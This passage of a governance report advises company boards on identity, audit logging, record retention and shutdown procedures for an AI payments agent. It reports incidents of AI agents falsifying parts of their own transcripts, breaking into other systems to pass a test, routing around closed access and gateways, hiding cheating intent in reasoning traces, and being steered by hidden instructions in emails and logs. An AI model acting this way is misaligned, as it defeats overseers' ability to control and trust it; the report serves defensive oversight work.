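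Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the missing pieces their proposed controls depend on. NIST's demonstration won't fill this gap soon. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, it is meant for agents in enterprise settings and for now excludes external agents from untrusted sources.

Until that changes, the company should treat a message from an outside agent much like an email from a stranger. The message can prompt an employee to phone the supplier, but it shouldn't be able to change a bank account. Contracts with regular partners can require each company to name an owner for its agents, keep records of hand-overs and provide a contact who can revoke an agent's access at any hour.

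The company should also consider how much its tokens reveal. Flanagan worries that outsiders could link an agent's activities to the person behind it and infer their plans or private circumstances. A service can often check that an agent has authority without knowing who granted it. The payments agent could send suppliers a reference number instead of the accounts manager's name, and the company could look up the name if a dispute arose.

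### When an authorised payment is wrong

The $14,200 invoice can pass every check even though the company should never have paid it. A dishonest employee could arrange a purchase order for unnecessary goods from a friend's business. The agent would match the invoice to the order, obtain a valid token and pay. Investigators could later prove which instance paid and on whose authority, but the company might not get its money back.

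Valid credentials also don't protect against an attacker's hidden instructions, and Otsuka and colleagues leave open whether any technical method could verify an agent's intent. The company should therefore limit each token as narrowly as the work allows.

Requiring a person to approve each payment may not help. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. The records would then show that the accounts manager had approved a payment nobody had really examined, which could mislead an investigator more than no approval would. The company should save these requests for rare events, such as the first payment to a new supplier.

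### Evidence a director should ask to see

In Gravitee's survey, organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but on average they actively monitored or secured only 47.1% of the agents they had deployed. Directors should therefore ask for records and demonstrations, and have internal auditors choose the cases. For the payments agent, the evidence would include:

- The register entry, with an owner who still works at the company and the date of the last review of permissions.
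- One past payment, chosen by an auditor, that staff can trace to an instance, a person and the limits on the token.
- The results of attempts to pay too much, change the bank account, reuse a token, use an expired one and use another instance's token.
- A demonstration in which staff revoke one instance's access while the others keep paying invoices.
- Proof that the credentials of retired agents no longer work.
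- A list of agents that still use shared or borrowed accounts, and of credentials that never expire, with a date for replacing each one.
- The name of whoever controls the identity service's signing key, and the result of a test of whether any agent can reach it.

If staff can't trace the payment to one instance, the audit committee could refuse to raise the agent's limits until they can.

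## Which records to keep

An auditor who traces a payment to instance 7 knows which agent made it and on whose authority, but not what the invoice contained, whether the agent had tried something else first, or whether anybody has edited the log since. The company has to decide in advance to record these things, because it usually can't recreate them afterwards.

### What an investigator has to establish

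*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have. An investigator must answer five questions, and the log has to meet a separate condition for each.

| Question | Condition | How a log can fail it |
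|---|---|---|
| What happened? | Action recoverability | It shows that the agent queried a database, but not what it asked for or received |
| In what context? | Lifecycle coverage | It shows the email, but not that a check had blocked an earlier version |
| Did the agent break a rule? | Policy checkability | It omits a fact that the rule depends on |
| Who was responsible? | Responsibility attribution | It shows that one agent called an outside service, but not that another agent gave it the task |
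| Can the evidence be trusted? | Evidence integrity | Someone could have edited it without leaving a trace |

A log can meet four of these conditions and still be inadequate for an investigation. For example, if anyone could have edited the log unnoticed, the answers to the other four questions are unreliable too. Nian and colleagues found no existing approach that covers all five conditions. They don't prove that the list is complete. They also don't say how well a log must meet each condition, so a company has to set its own standard.

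Gaps in a log are also hard to interpret. A missing approval record could mean that nobody approved the action or that the software didn't record approvals. The company can avoid this ambiguity by making the software write an entry at every stage, including "no approval required" where that applies.

### What to record

For an agent that could do serious harm, the company should keep:

- the system instructions (the standing text that tells the model how to behave) and every prompt, exactly as the model received them
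- every tool call, with the inputs the agent sent and the result it got back
- every approval, with the person's name, the time and what the person saw
- every refusal and retry, including actions that a control blocked
- every handover to another agent, with the task and the permissions that went with it
- the model's reasoning traces, where the developer provides them
- the exact versions of the model, the surrounding program and its settings
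- every change to the agent's permissions, with who made it and why

Companies often log an agent's tool calls but neglect its system instructions and model version. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two chatbot failures that would have been hard to explain without those records. In May 2025, a change to the system instructions of xAI's Grok led it to bring up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an update that made one of its models flatter users excessively. OpenAI thought the likely cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial individually.

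The company also needs to record both what a tool returned and what the model received, because the surrounding program sometimes shortens a tool's result before passing it to the model. A coding agent may fail to fix a bug because it never received the full error message, and a log of only the tool's output would make this look like the model's mistake.

In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends that approval records name the reviewer and state what that person can decide, what triggers a review and where the reviewer can escalate a problem. It warns against relying on an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight.

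### One payment in full

Suppose the payments agent receives an invoice for $8,750 from a supplier the company has never paid. Under company rules, a person must approve the first payment to any new supplier, and that person can't be the employee who added the supplier to the books. The full record has 12 entries.

| Entry | Time | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Task starts | 10:02:11 | Invoice number, the accounts manager's mandate, and versions of the model, instructions and permissions |
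| 2. Model receives the invoice | 10:02:12 | The complete text, including anything a human reader wouldn't see |
| 3. Agent fetches the purchase order | 10:02:14 | Order number sent; order for $8,750 returned, with the name of the employee who approved it |
| 4. Agent looks up the supplier | 10:02:16 | Supplier number sent; bank account returned, which a purchasing clerk added two days earlier; no past payments |
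| 5. Model requests a payment | 10:02:19 | The request and the reasoning trace before it |
| 6. Identity service refuses a token | 10:02:20 | Reason: a first payment needs a person's approval |
| 7. Accounts manager approves | 10:19:05 | Name, decision and a copy of what the approval screen showed |
| 8. Agent asks again and gets a token | 10:19:07 | The token's reference number and its limits |
| 9. Agent sends the payment request | 10:19:08 | Amount, payee and invoice number |
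| 10. Payment gateway checks it | 10:19:08 | The result of each check, including the hourly total |
| 11. Bank replies | 10:19:10 | Confirmation number |
| 12. Task ends | 10:19:11 | Paid, after one refusal and one retry |

Each entry also has its own number and the instance's identifier. If the agent had asked the warehouse agent to confirm the delivery, the record would include that handover and the warehouse agent's entries.

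Now suppose the log's format has no place for approvals, so entry 7 doesn't exist.

| Rule | With entry 7 | Without entry 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No payment exceeds $20,000 | Kept | Kept |
| Money goes only to the account on file | Kept | Kept |
| A person approves a first payment before it goes out | Kept | Impossible to decide |
| The approver didn't add the supplier | Kept | Impossible to decide |

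The log shows a refusal at 10:02 and a token at 10:19. Somebody probably approved the payment in between, but an employee might instead have switched off the rule, or the agent might have found a way around it. A record of permission changes could show that nobody switched off the rule, but it wouldn't show who, if anyone, approved the payment.

Nian and colleagues prove a general version of this. Every rule that a computer can check depends on a certain set of facts. If one of those facts is missing from every relevant entry, no one can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule, no matter how many other events it contains. At full speed the payments agent would add several hundred thousand entries a day, and none of them would help. An approval entry marked "none" would be far more useful, because it would prove a violation.

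The proof is short, and Nian and colleagues call it "not a deep result". Its practical lesson is to start with the rules the board cares about. For each one, staff can list the facts needed to check it and confirm that the log contains them all. This works for a rule such as "a person must approve first payments", but much less well for "the agent must not disclose anything that could identify a customer", because checking the second rule requires judgement about what the text reveals.

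### What to report and what to hold for investigators

Prompts and reasoning traces often contain private or commercially sensitive material, so a company can't put the full record into every incident report. Ezell and colleagues recommend that the company include a shorter set of facts in the report and keep a fuller set in case investigators ask for it.

| Subject | In the incident report | Held for investigators |
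|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the surrounding program, with times and identifiers |
| The model and its software | Exact versions, links to public documentation and non-sensitive settings | Internal documentation, training methods, test results and a log of changes |
| The tools | Name, version, what each tool can do and what access it requires | The actual calls and results, how the agent got access, errors, and the state of the tool before and after |

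Investigators may also need to reproduce the incident. For serious cases, Ezell and colleagues want developers to arrange secure access to the same version of the model, running in the same conditions. A deployer can't provide that access for a model it only rents, so the contract should require the developer to preserve that version for a stated time after an incident.

The fuller set of records matters when two explanations fit the public facts. In 2025, researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but outsiders can't tell from what it published whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as malicious and followed it anyway. The two faults need different repairs, and Ezell and colleagues point out that the logs and reasoning traces would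 help distinguish them.

A deployer also shouldn't count on the developer's copy of the logs. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers choose to have nothing stored. This protects privacy, but it means the only logs available are any the deployer kept itself.

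### How linked records expose a change

A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters that acts as its fingerprint. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, and changing a single digit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to write a second text that matches the fingerprint of the first. Software can use this to link the entries in a log:

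1. It computes the fingerprint of entry 1 and stores it.
2. It joins entry 2 to the fingerprint of entry 1, computes the fingerprint of the two together, and stores that.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so each fingerprint depends on everything before it.

In symbols, with H as the hash function:

fingerprint of entry *n* = H(entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

If someone later changes the approver's name in entry 7, an auditor's program that recomputes the entry's fingerprint will get a different result from the stored one. The forger could replace the stored fingerprint too, but then entry 8 would no longer match, because its fingerprint depends on the old one. To hide the change, the forger has to recompute every fingerprint from entry 7 to the end of the log.

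A computer can do that quickly, so a forger with full control of the store can produce a false log in which every link matches. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), a design for a gateway that checks agents' tool calls, notes that such a rewrite is detectable only if the latest fingerprint also exists outside the store. If the payments gateway sends its latest fingerprint to an outside service every minute, a forger can't alter anything older than a minute without creating a mismatch. At any moment, up to 30 recent payments could still be altered without detection.

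Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a log that only accepts additions, a log with linked fingerprints, and a log with digital signatures. Signatures let an outsider verify the log without trusting the company's own system. The log of an agent that moves money should have both signatures and linked fingerprints. As with the identity service, the signing key has to be out of the agents' reach.

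Fingerprints show that someone changed an entry but can't restore the original, so the company needs a second copy elsewhere. They also can't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

### Why agents must not write to the store

An agent that can write to its own log can omit or invent entries. METR found that some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. The software that carries out the agent's requests should therefore write the log, on a separate system for which the agent has no credential. For a payment, that software would record the amount it sent to the bank, and the agent's description of the payment would be further evidence to compare with that record.

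In Kodathala's design, the rules and the log both sit on a machine that the agent cannot log in to, but the log records only the calls that pass through the design's gateway. When Kodathala tested two agent programs with their built-in tools switched on, the model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action, bypassing the gateway. Even a well-protected, unaltered log would therefore have lacked the most important action.

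For the payments agent, the simplest way to find such a gap is to compare the log with the bank statement every day. If a payment is on the statement but not in the log, something bypassed the gateway. Many other actions have no independent record like this, so staff have to close the routes around the gateway and test that they no longer work.

Attackers can also get text into a log without access to any of the company's systems, because the log has to preserve what the agent read. In *Defensible Design for OpenClaw*, a security study of an open-source agent, Li, Li and Li (2026) warn that material from attackers can distort logs and remain there for later sessions to reuse. If the company uses another AI model to review the payments log, hidden instructions in an old invoice could mislead that model too. The reviewing model should not be able to change records or make payments. Li and colleagues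 also mention logs that leak credentials, so entry 8 contains the token's reference number instead of the token.

### How much storage this takes

Running at full speed all day, the payments agent would make 43,200 payments. With 12 entries of 2 kilobytes each, the log grows by:

43,200 × 12 × 2 kilobytes = about 1 gigabyte a day

Six months of records, at most 184 days, would take up about 191 gigabytes. Ten years would take up about 3.8 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. The real volume would be much lower, because the $1 million hourly cap would allow the agent to make 43,200 payments a day only if they averaged about $556 or less.

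Two kilobytes is enough for a tool call but not for a long prompt. If the model ran five times for each payment and received 40 kilobytes of text each time, the prompts would add about 1.6 terabytes over 184 days. Much of that text would be repeated system instructions, which the company could store once and refer to by their fingerprint. Either way, a deployer with one payments agent can't plausibly claim that storage costs too much.

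Developers have a harder problem because they have so many records. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents in its tests. If each were one megabyte, they would fill 481 terabytes, and searching them would cost more than keeping them. A developer might reasonably keep complete records for tests of dangerous abilities and shorter ones for routine work, but it may misjudge which work is routine.

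### What the measurements show

Nian and colleagues measured the delay with Aegis, a program that some of them had built. It checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, linked record. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and one call in a hundred was delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. The example payment above involves five requests from the agent, so the checks would add about 42 milliseconds. At 30 payments a minute, the agent has two seconds for each one, so the delay is a poor reason to leave out the log.

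Aegis also blocked all 48 of the attacks that the researchers had selected, and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Even if the attacks had been a random sample, which they weren't, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%. If Aegis wrongly stopped 1.2% of the payments agent's requests, and each payment took five requests, it would hold up roughly 2,500 genuine payments on a day when the agent ran at full speed. The rate for payments could be quite different, because the harmless calls in the test were mostly operations such as database queries and file reads.

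The same paper reports 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects. A scanning tool rated 269 of them critical, and 64% involved tools that accept the model's output without checking it. Nian and colleagues treat this as indirect evidence that most agents are unprepared for an audit. That conclusion goes further than the data, because the scan didn't measure how complete the projects' logs were, and a project with security flaws can still have good logs. Several of the six are also research projects that no company would use to pay suppliers.

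The researchers also tested what an investigator can recover when logs are missing. Their method hides a statistical signal in each agent's text, so someone with the key can later tell which agent wrote which part. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to the right agent. In a separate test with all identifying labels removed, it attributed 22% to 24% correctly, compared with at most 4% for other methods.

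This could help when agents write a report together and somebody copies it into an email without the log. It can't repair an altered record or show whether an agent followed a rule, and the company has to install it before the failure. If a payment record is missing, the bank's copy would be much more useful.

All three sets of results rely on tools that the researchers or their colleagues built, and nobody has yet tested the whole approach on one working system. The delay is the most convincing result because a company can easily repeat the measurement on its own agent.

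### How long the law requires companies to keep records

The EU's AI Act has the most specific rules. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. *Article 12* (European Commission) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 19* (activeMind.legal) sets the same minimum for providers, the companies that supply the systems. Other laws, especially data-protection law, can change the period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents that financial regulation already requires.

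No company has to follow these logging rules yet. The EU has postponed them, so guides that give August 2026 as the deadline are out of date. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official database of laws, sets these dates:

| Record | Minimum period | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of high-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring | Six months | From 2 December 2027 |
| Logs of high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Six months | From 2 August 2028 |
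| A developer's records of a serious incident | Five years | Now, if it signed the EU's code of practice |
| A developer's descriptions of a model, its tests and its safeguards | Ten years after the model goes on the market | Now, if it signed the code |

The rules cover a system already in use before its compliance date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the periods for developers and counts the five years from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later.

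An agent that only pays suppliers probably isn't high-risk under the Act. But its payments go in the company's accounts, which tax and accounting laws commonly require companies to keep for several years. The agent's log records why each payment was made, so it makes sense to keep the log as long as the accounts.

The legal minimum of six months is too short a time to keep logs for an agent that could do serious harm. One of the break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed from January to August 2026, so a company that deleted its logs after six months could have lost the evidence before anyone knew to look for it. The minimum is better suited to systems whose mistakes are noticed quickly.

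Authorities can also extend the retention period. Under the amended Act, the EU's AI Office can order a company it supervises to keep any data the Office considers necessary to check compliance. Its inspectors can enter the company's premises and copy records, and the Office can fine a company that refuses. The company therefore needs a way to suspend automatic deletion quickly, including for logs its software vendors hold.

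### Privacy and lawsuits

A complete log of the payments agent's activity contains suppliers' bank details, employees' names and whatever people wrote on their invoices. European data-protection law requires companies to keep only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. A complete log would also be valuable to a thief, so it may not be the best one to keep.

Deleting an entry from a linked log would break the chain. In Kodathala's design, the software encrypts the personal contents of each entry. When someone has a right to erasure, it clears the encrypted contents but keeps the entry. This works if the chain uses a fingerprint of the encrypted contents, because the fingerprint remains after the contents are cleared. An auditor can still confirm that the entry existed and that nobody replaced it, but can no longer read the erased contents. If those contents included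 the approver's name, nobody can recheck whether the approval followed the rule. The company should decide which facts it has a legal basis to keep before it gets its first erasure request.

A company can reduce the risk further by limiting who can read the log. Staff who reconcile payments need amounts and confirmation numbers but rarely need the full text of prompts. The company could store prompts and reasoning traces separately, require a second person to approve access, and delete them sooner than the rest of the log unless there is an investigation.

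Lawyers may have another reason to want less recorded. In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, a process called discovery. A reasoning trace containing the line "this invoice looks suspicious, but the deadline is today" would be awkward for a company that had paid a fraudster. But the same trace might be the company's only proof that it had working controls, much as Boeing's detailed reports helped its directors win.

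Deleting logs on a fixed schedule is normal, but a court can punish a company for deleting them once a lawsuit is likely. The audit committee should therefore approve the schedule before anything goes wrong and ask who has authority to suspend it. A company that gets a request to preserve documents, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face incident, has very little time to find out which systems delete records automatically.

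### How far to trust reasoning traces

Reasoning traces can reveal intentions that actions alone don't. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote in its trace that it would skip some checks on its code to pass an evaluation. Without the trace, an investigator might have taken this for an ordinary mistake.

A reasoning trace doesn't always match the process that produced the answer. Training can make the mismatch worse. Ezell and colleagues describe research which found that strong penalties for writing about cheating can teach a model to hide its intention and cheat anyway. Many deployers also receive only a summary of the trace, or nothing, because developers treat the full text as a trade secret.

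Investigators should therefore use a trace as a lead and check it against the tool calls. If the payments agent wrote in its trace that it compared the invoice with the purchase order, the log should contain the call that fetched the order, which is entry 3 in the example. If that entry is missing, the trace is wrong. The rules that matter most to a board shouldn't depend on traces, and none of the four rules in the example does.

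### Whether blocking matters more

A perfect log of the payments agent's actions wouldn't stop it from sending $18 million to a fraudster in half an hour. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to control what agents can do, notes that logging after the event supports an audit but cannot prevent an irreversible effect. A company that could use only one control for this agent should choose the $1 million cap.

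Companies seldom face that choice, because the gateway that blocks a payment can record it at the same time. In a standard set of simulated banking tasks, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven harmful requests that attackers had induced agents to make, but it also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. Companies need a record of blocked requests to find such mistakes and decide whether to change the rule.

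Blocking also works only for rules someone has already written, so it wouldn't catch a dishonest employee who approves purchase orders for a friend's business. The company may discover the fraud a year later, when an auditor notices that the same employee approved all of that supplier's orders. The auditor can see the pattern only if the log kept the name in entry 3.

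## Setting up a shutdown procedure

The $1 million hourly cap limits how fast the payments agent can lose money, but staff still have to stop the agent and deal with the invoices it was handling. That takes five steps, and payments may continue if staff take only one.

### What to stop first

| Step | What it does | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Close the payment gateway to the agent and revoke its credentials | Blocks new payments from every instance | The agent keeps paying while staff look for its instances |
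| 2. Halt the model | Ends the loop that produces requests | The agent looks for another way to finish its task |
| 3. Stop any agents it started | Ends work it handed to others | A second agent carries out the first one's request |
| 4. Cancel queued work | Removes payments set for later | The bank sends tonight's payments although the agent is off |
| 5. Move the work to people or a simpler system | Gets urgent invoices paid | Managers restart the agent too early because suppliers are complaining |

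Staff should close the gateway first. Every payment passes through it, so one change there blocks all the instances at once. The gateway itself has to refuse the agent's requests, because if staff only stop the identity service from issuing tokens, an unused token will still work for up to two minutes.

Halting the model first would be slower, because staff would have to find every instance. Companies also often run programs under software that restarts anything that crashes, so an instance could be back seconds after someone shuts it down. Staff have to switch off these automatic restarts too. They shouldn't leave the model running for long without its credentials, because it may look for others, as OpenAI's agents did.

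The delegation chain shows which other agents received work from this one. Staff should stop those agents before emptying the queue, or the agents could refill it. Closing the gateway won't stop payments the bank already holds for a later date, so somebody has to cancel those with the bank.

The last step can usually wait an hour. The consulting firm Bain recommends that an agent be able to switch to a simpler rule-based mode or hand its work to a person. For the payments agent, the simpler mode could be a program that pays only fixed monthly bills, such as rent, while clerks handle the urgent invoices.

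This order suits an agent whose main danger is what it sends out. If an agent is adjusting factory machinery or moving a customer database, suddenly cutting its access could do more damage than letting it finish the current step. Engineers should decide beforehand where such an agent can safely stop. They also need a rule for when an attacker may have taken control of it, because letting it continue to a safe point might then be more dangerous than cutting its access immediately.

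### Half-finished payments and evidence

After closing the gateway, staff should sort the payments by how far each one got. The gateway can drop any payment it hasn't sent to the bank and mark the invoice unpaid. If the bank has confirmed a payment, the company can only ask for the money back.

The difficult payments are those the gateway has sent but the bank hasn't confirmed. Staff should mark each one "unknown" and ask the bank what happened before anyone pays the invoice again, to avoid paying a supplier twice. If the agent makes 30 payments a minute and the bank replies within two seconds, only about one payment is unconfirmed at any time. If replies take a minute, about 30 are unconfirmed, worth up to $600,000.

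Bain also recommends automatic rollback, in which software undoes recent changes when an agent's performance falls below a set level. This works well for a changed database record, but it can't recover money that a fraudster has already transferred elsewhere.

Halting an agent can destroy evidence. The text a model is working on may exist only in the memory of the program running it, which the computer clears when the program closes. Staff should freeze the program and copy its memory before shutting it down. They should also copy the queue of pending tasks before cancelling it, and disable credentials rather than delete them, so that investigators can see what each one permitted.

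None of this should delay closing the gateway. The audit record is on a separate system that the agent can't change, so the company loses little evidence by blocking payments first. Staff should record who ordered each step, when they ordered it and when it took effect. The board can use those times to check management's estimate of the exposure.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because nobody stopped a faulty program in time. The program was ordinary software, not AI. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stockbrokers, details the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

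In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers but missed the eighth, which still contained an old, defective function. When the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August, the function began placing trades to fill customers' orders and didn't stop when the orders had been filled. Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades, and Knight had lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

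Knight had several chances to prevent this or cut it short. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the error, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. Senior staff could see the shares accumulating, but their monitoring tool didn't display the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

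Knight's technologists then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so the old function started running on those as well. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. It did have automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so it evidently knew how to build them.

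Knight had a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but didn't ask whether its other systems needed better limits.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, much less than the firm had lost. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. Its parent company merged with another trading firm in July 2013.

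The clearest lesson for a company with agents is to stop the system before looking for the cause of a fault. A technologist who expects to find the fault in five minutes has a good reason to leave the system running, but the search will often take longer.

### What trading rules require now

The market access rule, which Knight broke, still applies to US brokers. It requires controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would exceed a preset financial limit or appear to be mistakes or duplicates. Brokers must review these controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

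EU law also requires an emergency switch for firms that trade by algorithm. Since January 2018, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has required these firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. The regulation's term for this is "kill functionality". It also requires limits on orders.

These rules don't cover an agent that only pays suppliers, but a board could borrow from them. The $1 million cap works much like the US limit because it blocks a payment before the bank receives it. A board could also ask the chief executive to certify each year that the agent's stop mechanism works. The board should read the wording carefully, because Knight's chief executive signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply without noticing that this was different from certifying that its controls complied.

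### A graduated stop for the payments agent

A graduated stop gives staff milder options than a full shutdown. Each level keeps the limits of the previous one. The triggers and amounts below are examples.

| Level | Trigger | What happens | Who may order it | Who may lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Slow down | An unexplained change, such as a sharp fall in invoices held for review | At most 3 payments a minute | Monitoring software or any finance employee on duty | The manager on duty |
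| 2. Restrict | One confirmed wrong payment | Only suppliers the company has paid before, and at most $2,000 each | Monitoring software or the manager on duty | The finance director |
| 3. Suspend | Five suspicious payments in ten minutes, or a serious alert that nobody answers | No payments, though the agent can still read invoices | Monitoring software or anyone on duty in finance or security | The finance director, once staff know the cause |
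| 4. Shut down | The agent uses a credential nobody gave it, hides an action, or pays after a suspension | All five steps | The manager on duty or the security staff on duty | The chief risk officer, after calling the audit committee's chair |

At level 1 the agent would need about 17 minutes to reach its $1 million cap, ten times as long as at full speed, giving someone time to review the payments. At level 2 it could send at most $6,000 a minute, or $180,000 in half an hour.

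The gateway has to enforce these limits, because an instruction to slow down would depend on the agent's cooperation, which the company may have lost. Staff should also be free to skip the milder levels and go straight to level 4.

Stopping the agent should require less authority than restarting it, because a mistaken restart can repeat the failure, while a mistaken stop delays some payments. At level 3, a junior employee working alone at two in the morning can suspend the agent, but only the finance director can restart it.

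The chief risk officer, rather than the finance team, decides when to lift a shutdown, because the finance team gains from getting its agent back quickly. Before allowing a restart, the chief risk officer should see a diagnosis of the cause, a test showing that the repair works, and the results of a search of older records for similar events. The agent should then run at level 2 for about a day, in case the diagnosis was wrong.

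### One switch or several levels

The best argument for a single switch is that people under pressure can use it without diagnosing the problem. To choose between four levels, they have to decide what has gone wrong, and Knight's staff acted on a mistaken diagnosis. Managers may also keep trying the mildest level because it causes the least trouble. A partial restriction can fail if the agent finds a way around it. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it closed the route that agents had used before, but the agents found another. A single switch is also easier to maintain, since every extra level can break.

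But a switch that stops everything is frightening to use. A manager who expects a full stop to leave 500 suppliers unpaid and bring an angry call from the finance director will probably wait for more evidence, but might slow the agent down at the first odd payment. For some agents a full stop is itself dangerous, as it might be for one that assigns ambulances. Graduated limits also let software act on weak evidence, because a mistake at level 1 does very little harm.

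The choice depends mainly on how much harm a full stop would do. Suppliers can usually wait a day for their money, so the payments company should shut its agent down readily and treat the lower levels mostly as automatic precautions. A hospital needs more levels, with a well-staffed fallback at each. Both should default to a full stop when nobody can explain what the agent is doing or when it seems to be evading controls.

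### False alarms and unanswered alerts

Suppose that stopping the payments agent for an hour costs $5,000 in clerks' time and late fees, and that ignoring a real failure costs the full $1 million that the cap allows. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure is above:

$5,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 0.5%

On these figures, the company would still break even if 199 of every 200 stops were false alarms.

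The sum leaves out the effect of false alarms on the people who answer them. A monitor that wrongly flags one payment in a thousand would produce about 43 false flags on a day when the agent runs at full speed. If every flag stopped the agent for an hour, it would be off nearly two-thirds of the time, and someone would soon switch the monitor off. It is better to hold each flagged payment for a person to check and suspend the agent only after five flags in ten minutes. If false flags are independent, this rule would suspend the agent by mistake about once every three months.

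In practice, false flags tend to cluster, such as when a large supplier changes the layout of its invoices, so the true rate would be higher. An attacker who knew the trigger could also send five strange invoices to stop the company's payments. Bain points out that a kill switch is useless without signals for when to use it, so the quality of the monitor matters as much as the switch.

An alert is also useless if nobody answers it. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came shortly after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. The payments company could have its software page the manager on duty, page a deputy after three minutes, and suspend the agent after six if neither has answered.

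Because of the cap, the worst-case loss is $1 million whether the limit is six minutes or 50. The shorter limit saves money when the agent would take more than six minutes to reach the cap. The automatic action should be to suspend the agent, because staff can easily reverse a suspension and the agent's program stays in memory for investigators.

### OpenAI's rules after July 2026

OpenAI set out new rules for stopping its own agents in the August technical report. Monitors that read the models' reasoning now notify security and research staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes of concerning activity being discovered. The most severe alerts, such as an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiments involved. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false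 positive.

On 27 June the on-call staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that the alert was false to let it continue.

However, the rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a false positive. The June responders had correctly traced the alert to a hacking test, and someone could treat that explanation as enough to close the alert. OpenAI's planned list of triggers reduces this risk because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents, which the responders had also seen. The rule would be stronger if it also required responders to check whether anyone had authorised the activity, because correctly explaining an alert doesn't make the activity acceptable.

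Together, the two periods allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the decision to pause, even if OpenAI meets its notification goal. That is much shorter than the five and a half hours of 19 July. The agents' break-in at Hugging Face took most of a day, so a decision within an hour could have been soon enough. An hour would be far too slow for the payments agent, which could send $36 million in that time if it had no cap. A company that copies OpenAI's rules should therefore set the periods according to its own exposure.

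In August OpenAI was still building two parts of the system. One would end a test automatically if the staff it paged didn't respond within a short period. The other would let responders halt tests across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task. In its description, OpenAI doesn't mention halting every model descended from the same original, a step that took ten days in July.

OpenAI also promised to clarify who decides when to pause work, isolate systems and return them to service. The August report doesn't name those people. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board should ask who they are, and above all who approves a restart.

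### Microsoft's two approaches

Microsoft wants to train its models never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). The draft, published in September, also requires the models to treat any violation of the code as a failure, even if they complete the task. This second rule addresses the problem at OpenAI, where agents broke into other systems to do well on a test.

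*Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft's 37-page draft code is meant to guide development in 2027 and beyond. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, told Reuters that the company would use the code in training after six weeks of public comment. Nobody yet knows how well the trained models will follow it.

In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies assume any advanced model could be compromised and treat it as they would a powerful insider (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). He wants an authorised person to always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task, using controls outside the model.

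The two approaches are compatible, but a board should rely on Nadella's. Training is worthwhile because it may make a model less likely to resist shutdown, but a kill switch has to work even when the training has failed. Nadella says companies can't trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. He also argues that no important outcome should depend on a single model. This makes stopping easier, because a company with a second way to pay its suppliers loses less by switching off the first.

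### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

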